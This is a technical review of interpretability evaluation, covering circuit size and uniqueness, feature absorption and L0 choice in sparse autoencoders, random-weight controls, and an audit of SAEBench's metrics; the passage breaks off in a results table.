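Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged models in 30 of 32 cases. They were 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller in the most extreme run. The same pruning without training left circuits 7.4 times larger on average than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which were in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A circuit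 from the unchanged model needed 61 heads for the same accuracy, 25 of which were in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Training can shrink a circuit this much while leaving the behaviour nearly intact, so circuit size can't be a fixed property of the behaviour. The condensed circuit also describes the adapted model, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) was a median of 9% higher than the original's. Counting edges ignores the added weights and any computation that training moved inside the remaining components. The condensed circuits still give some information about the original models, since they predicted those models' errors better than equally large circuits from the unchanged weights did in 10 of 11 comparisons.

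Small circuits do have the practical advantage that researchers can test every subset of their edges. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar tested 19 condensed circuits this way and found that 11 contained no smaller circuit that worked. In the worst of the other eight, 3 of the 12 edges were enough.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. The first is to accept several explanations, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, and researchers should say which of these goals it serves. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. Chen and colleagues likewise consider each circuit meaningful and causally relevant,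 but one of many ways to implement the behaviour.

Explanations that agree on one test may predict different results on another. The circuit with only A predicts every output of the toy network, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off also needs to know about B. Stricter tests are therefore still needed when the goal is control rather than truth, because fewer explanations will pass if they have to predict the effects of more interventions.

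The other response is to adopt such tests from the start. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that interventions on single nodes are enough to distinguish the candidate circuits in the toy network. If the input is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when the experimenter sets B to 0. Only the circuit with both nodes passes, so the stricter test selects the largest candidate, which a preference for small circuits would have rejected.

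A real model allows an enormous number of interventions, and Wang and colleagues could test only a few of the subsets their completeness criterion covers. Méloux and colleagues also think uniqueness may be unattainable, because it may depend on assumptions that are unrealistic for neural networks.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models share an explanation without having to choose one. The method makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. Two models count as equivalent if a model's internal vectors are at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants. The method distinguished networks built to follow different algorithms for the same task. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 and Pythia models had average scores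 of 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, models in a family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their vectors similar even if their algorithms differed.

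## Sparse autoencoders: why sparsity and reconstruction can mislead

A sparse dictionary, like a small circuit, is not necessarily the right one. Yet researchers compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly on sparsity and reconstruction, which training already optimises.

### Why sparsity became the yardstick

If the superposition hypothesis is right, only a few of a network's features are active at a time. The true description of any activation vector is then a short list of features, so it makes sense to look for a dictionary that gives short lists. Short lists are also easier to read. The approach has had some success, since the latents are often interpretable. According to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of tests for SAEs, many researchers also relied on sparsity and reconstruction, despite their known limitations, because each of the other available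 tests covered only one aspect of quality.

Sparsity has two measures. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and L1 is the sum of their strengths. Researchers report L0, but many SAEs are trained using L1 as an approximation to it. The standard design fixes the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower L1 without making the SAE any sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

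A common measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always giving the average vector. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model instead. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the model continue, and records how well it predicts the next token:

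$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

*H*<sub>orig</sub> is the model's normal prediction loss, *H*\* is the loss with the reconstruction, and *H*₀ is the loss when the activation is all zeros. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12. The SAE then recovers (3.3 − 12) / (3.0 − 12), or 97% of the loss, even though a rise of 0.3 in the loss makes the model's perplexity 35% higher. The percentage is so high because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

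An SAE's reconstruction error can understate how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. The post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* compares SAE reconstructions with random changes to the activation that have the same error size, and finds that the reconstructions change the predictions significantly more.

Because reconstruction normally improves as more latents become active, researchers train each type of SAE at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction against L0. A new design counts as an improvement if it reconstructs better at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of an SAE with unlimited width, which could store a separate latent for every possible vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible point on the plot, but it would be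 a lookup table that explains nothing.

### A worse dictionary with a better score

The same thing can happen on a small scale in an ordinary SAE. Suppose a model represents the features "starts with S" and "the word 'short'" as perpendicular unit vectors *f*₁ and *f*₂. The activation is *f*₁ on "sun" and *f*₁ + *f*₂ on "short", which has both features.

A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. The alternative dictionary keeps the first latent but replaces the second with a merged direction, (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, which reproduces the vector for "short" at a strength of √2.

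| Dictionary | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | L0 on "short" | L1 on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | starts with S (1) | starts with S (1), short (1) | 2 | 2 |
| Merged | starts with S (1) | merged latent (1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, and the merged one is sparser, so it scores better on the usual plot. But its first latent has to stay off when the word is "short". The encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with *f*₁ − *f*₂, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". A researcher who looks at the words that activate this latent most strongly will see only words that start with S, and will have no reason to suspect that "short" is an exception.

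Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and proved that sparsity encourages it whenever one feature implies another. They let the amount of absorption, *δ*, vary from 0 to 1. Reconstruction is perfect for every value of *δ*, while the average L1 from the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general}}$$

where *p*<sub>both</sub> is the probability that both features are present and *p*<sub>general</sub> the probability that only the general one is. More absorption therefore always means a lower penalty, so training has no reason to stop halfway. The proof lets the merged direction grow longer than 1, which is why L1 on "short" drops to 1 in this formula and not to 1.41. With the length fixed at 1, L1 on "short" is 1 − *δ* + √(1 + *δ*²), which also falls steadily as *δ* rises, so the conclusion survives.

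Chanin and colleagues then trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), it learned exactly the merged solution for that pair and represented the other two correctly. The SAE still absorbed part of the general feature even when the specific one appeared without it 5% of the time. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes stayed on when the specific feature was present, but at 0.22 instead of 1.

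### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. In one public SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

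To check whether latent 1085 had taken over the spelling information, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to find the direction in the model's activations that represents an initial S. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's spelling answer far more than ablating any other latent, but had no significant effect once they had removed the latent's component along the probe direction.

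To measure how common this is, they defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. A second or third latent counts if adding it clearly improves detection, as when an SAE has separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each word, find the latent whose ablation most reduces the model's score for the right letter.
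4. Count the word as absorbed if that latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. So making an SAE wider or sparser improves its position on the plot but also makes its general latents less reliable. The measure probably misses many cases, because it excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. It also doesn't work after layer 17, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token. On the other hand, the researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and first letters are a narrow subject with an unusually clear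 hierarchy.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeats the test on other SAEs and also finds more absorption with greater width and sparsity. But in some of the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no latent for the letter. A latent can therefore miss many of a letter's words without absorption, but either way the SAE is sparse and fails to represent the concept.

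### When the right dictionary loses

Absorption does not worsen reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a second fault, in which a wrong dictionary reconstructs better than the right one when L0 is lower than the number of features present.

Suppose that A and B are perpendicular features of length 1, that B is present in half the inputs containing A, and that the SAE may use only one latent on these inputs. A latent that points exactly along A has a squared error of 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, which averages 0.5. A latent that points along A + ½B has an error of 0.2 in both cases. Training will therefore produce the second latent, which mixes the two features but has less than half the error.

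Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and built an SAE by hand with exactly the right directions. They then limited it to an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE trained at the same L0. The correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88 and the trained one 2.73, even though the trained one's latents were mixtures of several features. Researchers who judged training methods by plotting L0 against reconstruction would therefore reject one that always found the true features.

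In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it when training continued with L0 set to 1.8. This is expected, because the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when L0 is below its true value. A latent also mixes in a *negative* amount of any feature that tends to be absent when its own is present. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

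An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, though many latents remain correct. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose judging L0 by the average cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. Mixing raises this similarity, and on the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at detecting labelled concepts. Public SAEs commonly have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this standard.

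The figure of 200 is uncertain. One of the overlap curves for Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range, and the authors recommend the measure for ruling out bad values of L0 rather than for finding the best one. In the first-letter study, the cleanest latents appeared at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, but those SAEs were of a different type. The best L0 may well also vary between concepts.

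### High explained variance, few true features

The data in *Sparse but Wrong* were fairly easy because 50 features fit into 100 dimensions without superposition. At the right L0, the trained SAE found them all. Korznikov and colleagues made the problem harder by putting 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

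They tried four designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

- TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents on every input.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 over a batch, so one input may use more and another fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents for each input.

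When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of language models, all four SAE designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the difference in how many features the SAEs had recovered.

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. The common features may be enough for a rough summary of what a model represents, but someone searching for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when the model is deceiving a user, would probably not find it.

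The features in this test were independent, unlike real ones. TopK again came closest to the true features on a separate set of artificial data with correlated features. Its advantage may be limited to artificial data, because on a real language model TopK did no better than the other designs against the controls that Korznikov and colleagues tried next.

### SAEs with random parts

When a model's features are unknown, researchers can still test how well an SAE does if it is prevented from learning. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three restricted versions. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction.

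- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change. The encoder trains normally.
- Frozen encoder: each latent responds to a random direction, and only its threshold and its decoder direction train.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains normally.

They compared the versions on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing. In the interpretability test, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5. The probing test picks the single latent that best separates examples of a labelled concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measures its accuracy. The editing test uses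 the RAVEL score for swapping latents.

The headline results are close: 0.87 against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these scores don't come from one control. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder, and the other two to the soft-frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, are less even:

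| Version | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing result is the most damaging for SAEs. A control with random directions and a trained encoder scores within 0.03 of an ordinary SAE. The gap is wider at layer 19, where the ordinary SAE scores 0.81 and the best control 0.76. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so the best one scores well however the dictionary was made.

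In editing, however, the frozen decoder loses most of the ordinary SAE's advantage. It scores 0.55 on RAVEL, where a swap with no effect scores about 0.5. At layer 19 and in Llama 3 8B, the controls closely match the ordinary SAEs, but this is not informative because the ordinary SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than a swap with no effect.

Across all models and layers, ordinary SAEs were also significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. The tests are also imperfect. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* finds several of SAEBench's metrics noisy or invalid.

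### Is a cosine similarity of 0.8 still random?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, so it matters a lot whether it is a random control. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature's exact direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and they conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions.

But a latent can represent a feature without pointing exactly at it. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a rotation of 37 degrees. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, and rotating it 37 degrees towards the feature raises this to about 0.6. That is about thirty times the chance level, though it wouldn't count as recovery in the synthetic experiment. The encoder can also learn exactly when the feature is present.

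The results under tighter limits support the same conclusion. The second column shows the highest similarity a latent can reach with a feature if it starts out perpendicular to that feature. All rows use directions drawn uniformly at random. The frozen decoder in the table above instead used directions drawn to match the spread of real activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

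| Minimum similarity to the starting direction | Reachable similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the drop in reconstruction and editing performance comes in the last step, when the directions can no longer move at all. Small movements therefore account for much of that performance, which suggests that they are learned and useful. Only probing performance stays about the same throughout.

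Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because the directions in ordinary SAEs also move little early in training. After 10% of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their starting points. They take this as a sign that SAEs reach good scores without discovering new directions. It could equally mean that the soft-frozen version resembles a partly trained SAE, which would make its good scores less surprising.

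The interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Only the control with a frozen encoder randomises this, since the other two restrict the decoder, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The controls therefore give good reason to distrust reconstruction and single-latent probing as evidence of true features, but much less reason to think that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three controls with any new SAE design and reporting the gap between the design and the controls separately for each test.

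### SAEs on random transformers

Another check is to randomise the model being explained rather than the SAE. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that some saliency methods still highlighted much the same pixels, so those maps can't be explaining what the classifier learned.

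Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each normal model and on three random versions: the model before training, the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread, and the model with all weights except the trained token vectors replaced in this way. A fourth version, a control that ought to fail, kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

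A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated that latent. Scores for random and trained transformers were similar in many settings, particularly in the larger models. Only the control scored near chance. Explained variance showed the same pattern. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the results.

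The likely reason is that a random transformer still preserves the identity of each input token. Each token starts with its own vector, and random layers transform that vector without erasing it. Heap and colleagues show the simplest case with a single matrix. If the input is a sparse sum of features, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying by random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, the same sparse sum with different directions. An SAE can correctly recover those directions. The published examples from random models include latents for the words "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". A latent that fires on one word is easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score even though the model has computed nothing of interest.

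Loss recovered can't settle the matter, because a random transformer predicts text so badly that its loss is poor with or without the SAE. What did separate trained models from random ones was a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

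A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on "growth", "development", "business" and "economy" has an entropy of 2. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

Entropy alone does not measure quality, since the control had high entropy throughout. Its latents fired on many unrelated tokens, and no description could predict when they would fire. In random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, and an average interpretability score does not distinguish these from single-word latents. Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models in other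 settings. Automated interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

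## SAEBench: an audit of a benchmark's own metrics

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they judged sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for comparing SAEs. The benchmark gives each SAE eight scores and doesn't combine them, since any weighting would be arbitrary. They released a first version in December 2024 and a full one in March 2025, with results for more than 200 SAEs. In May 2026 Chanin, who had helped write SAEBench's absorption test, published an audit of the benchmark's metrics and recommended that researchers stop using two of them.

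### What each evaluation computes

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretation | How well a language model can predict, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can detect a labelled concept from only 1, 2 or 5 latents |
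| Absorption | How much of the information about a word's first letter sits in latents other than the letter's own |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or Nobel laureate and leaves the others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
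| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not other knowledge |

For automated interpretation, GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 latents and then uses each description to predict which of 14 texts activate the latent. Ten of the texts are random and four activate the latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets, such as identifying the language of a text or a person's profession from a biography. The method picks the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples.

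The unlearning test selects latents that activate often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia articles, then sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score is the lowest accuracy on questions about dangerous biology among settings that keep at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects. Gemma 2 2B scored well enough to be tested on only one of the existing sets of unlearning questions.

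SCR and TPP were new, and both work by setting latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a stricter test than steering, because a concept disappears only if the experimenter has found all the latents that carry it. For SCR, they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. They then zero the latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set:

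$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Each *A* is an accuracy on the balanced set, and *A*<sub>unbiased</sub> is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If the ablation raises the biased classifier's accuracy from 65% to 77%, and the unbiased classifier's accuracy is 95%, the score is (77 − 65) / (95 − 65), or 0.4. The score is negative if the ablation lowers the biased classifier's accuracy.

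TPP needs no bias in the data. The experimenter trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions, and zeroes the latents that matter most for one of them:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

*A<sub>j</sub>* is the normal accuracy of the classifier for class *j*, and *A<sub>i,j</sub>* is its accuracy after ablating the latents for class *i*. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by an average of 2, the contribution is 18 points, or 0.18. The SAEBench paper prints the differences the other way round, which would give good SAEs negative scores. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a later paper that uses the metric, uses the signs given above.

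### Different tests, different winners

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on the same data in the same order, with 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six target levels of sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven on loss recovered when L0 was below 100. But at the largest size and an L0 of 40 to 200, they did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs but did worse on absorption.

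Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretation for every design. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most designs. The best L0 also depended on the test. Descriptions of latents were often more accurate at a low L0, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best at values above 400, far higher than researchers usually choose. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

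Several results already gave reason for caution. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR when the team used Pythia 160M instead of Gemma 2 2B, possibly because the smaller model represents concepts like professions less well. SAEs for a randomly initialised transformer scored higher on TPP than SAEs for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because TPP measures changes relative to each model's own classifiers, and the random model's classifiers start from much lower accuracy.

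Karvonen and colleagues also reversed a finding from the first release. The original SAE design, ReLU, had seemed to show less absorption than the others, but after they improved its training, it showed the most. They think the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents never fired.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin audited sparse probing, automated interpretation, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sae-probes, a variant of sparse probing that was added to the suite later. The audit excludes unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which tests for one specific fault.

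Most of the evaluations involve randomness, for example in sampling texts or training classifiers. To measure its effect, Chanin ran each of these five times on one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The table gives the standard deviation of the five scores, the same figure as a percentage of the mean, and the smallest difference between two SAEs that one run on each can establish.

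| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | As % of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (Disentangle) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
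| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column comes from a *t*-test. If a single score has standard deviation *s*, the difference between two scores has standard deviation *s*√2. With a known *s*, the difference would have to exceed 1.96 times this value to be significant at the 95% level. But Chanin estimated *s* from only five runs, so the multiplier rises to 2.78:

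$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For TPP with 50 latents, 3.93 × 0.021 is 0.083, so a researcher who measures 0.09 for one SAE and 0.15 for another, a difference of 0.06, can't say which is better. With 10 latents, the setting Chanin treats as standard, TPP is even noisier relative to its mean, which is 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010.

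The percentages make the probing metrics look more reliable than they are, because probing accuracies rarely fall far below 0.7. Sparse probing with one latent has slightly more noise than SCR with 10 latents (0.009 against 0.008), although its percentage is about a quarter as large. Rescoring a single SAE can't show how the noise compares with the differences between SAEs, which is the comparison that matters.

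Averaging several evaluation runs of each SAE lowers the threshold, by Chanin's formula, to about 2.3*s* with three runs and 1.5*s* with five (the audit itself gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which don't follow from the formula). Rescoring is fairly quick, since all the original evaluations together take about 110 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card. However, rescoring reduces only the noise from evaluation. Two SAEs of the same design also differ because of chance in their training, and averaging that out requires training each design several times.

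### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 27 points along the way. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's Disentangle score improved during training, but SCR and TPP scores with 50 or more latents ablated fell for all four SAEs.

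Karvonen and colleagues reported SCR and TPP with 20 latents and warned that the patterns break down at 500, so the falls at 500 are little evidence about the benchmark as they used it. At 20, TPP rose slightly for three of the four SAEs and fell slightly for the fourth. But SCR for the BatchTopK SAEs fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens at 20 latents, and by 0.065 and 0.033 at 10, so using 500 latents can't explain the decline. Over the whole of training, even the smallest of these falls exceeds the smallest reliable difference in the table.

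Chanin treats a falling score as proof of a bad metric, which assumes that SAEs improve with training. They do improve at what training rewards, but training for sparsity also encourages absorption, so an SAE could become worse at separating concepts. The result is a strong reason to suspect SCR, but it doesn't prove that the metric is bad.

### Telling close variants apart

Researchers who develop SAEs mostly compare small changes to a design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training runs for each. He then split the variance of every score into differences between variants, between training runs of the same variant, and between points within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share due to the variants was above 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

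Only 7 of 34 metrics passed that mark. Three of them measure reconstruction, one is the proportion of latents that ever fire, and the others are sae-probes with 1 and with 5 latents and RAVEL's Disentangle score. Twelve more metrics gave weak evidence of a difference, and fifteen gave none. Fourteen of the 34 metrics are SCR and TPP with different numbers of latents, so the total counts the same tests several times.

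The metrics also ranked the same SAEs differently. Chanin found an average rank correlation between metrics of 0.44 (1 would mean identical rankings) for the four very different SAEs from the longer training runs. The average was 0.08 for the close variants, which sparse probing with one latent tended to rank in the opposite order to sparse probing with ten.

Part of this may not be a flaw in the metrics, because nobody knows whether the four variants differ in quality, and a good metric should not separate SAEs that are equally good. Still, a researcher who ran SAEBench once on such variants would get a winner on every metric, and chance would largely determine the winner on most of them.

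### A model with 16,384 known features

A metric can give steady scores and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested the metrics on artificial data with known features. The data come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark designed to be larger and more realistic than earlier artificial tests. It has 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and an activation vector is the sum of these, each multiplied by a random strength, plus a constant.

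The features imitate several properties that researchers expect of features in language models. A few features are common and most are rare. Two-thirds of them form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Features with the same parent are never active together, just as no animal is both a dog and a bird. Other features tend to occur together.

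The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. Two scores compare them with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs match as well as possible overall, and averages the cosine similarity of their directions:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

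Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the direction of latent *j* and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of its partner. The other score, F1, tests whether a latent fires at the right times. It combines the latent's precision and recall as a detector of its feature:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a latent fires 100 times, 80 of them correctly, and the feature occurs 160 times, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

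The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the true feature labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Matryoshka SAEs led on both truth scores despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed best but did badly on both truth scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstructions of Matching Pursuit SAEs improved while their latents got worse, so these SAEs were exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

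Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these data and built artificial versions of three tests. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and each of the two truth scores.

| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
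| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
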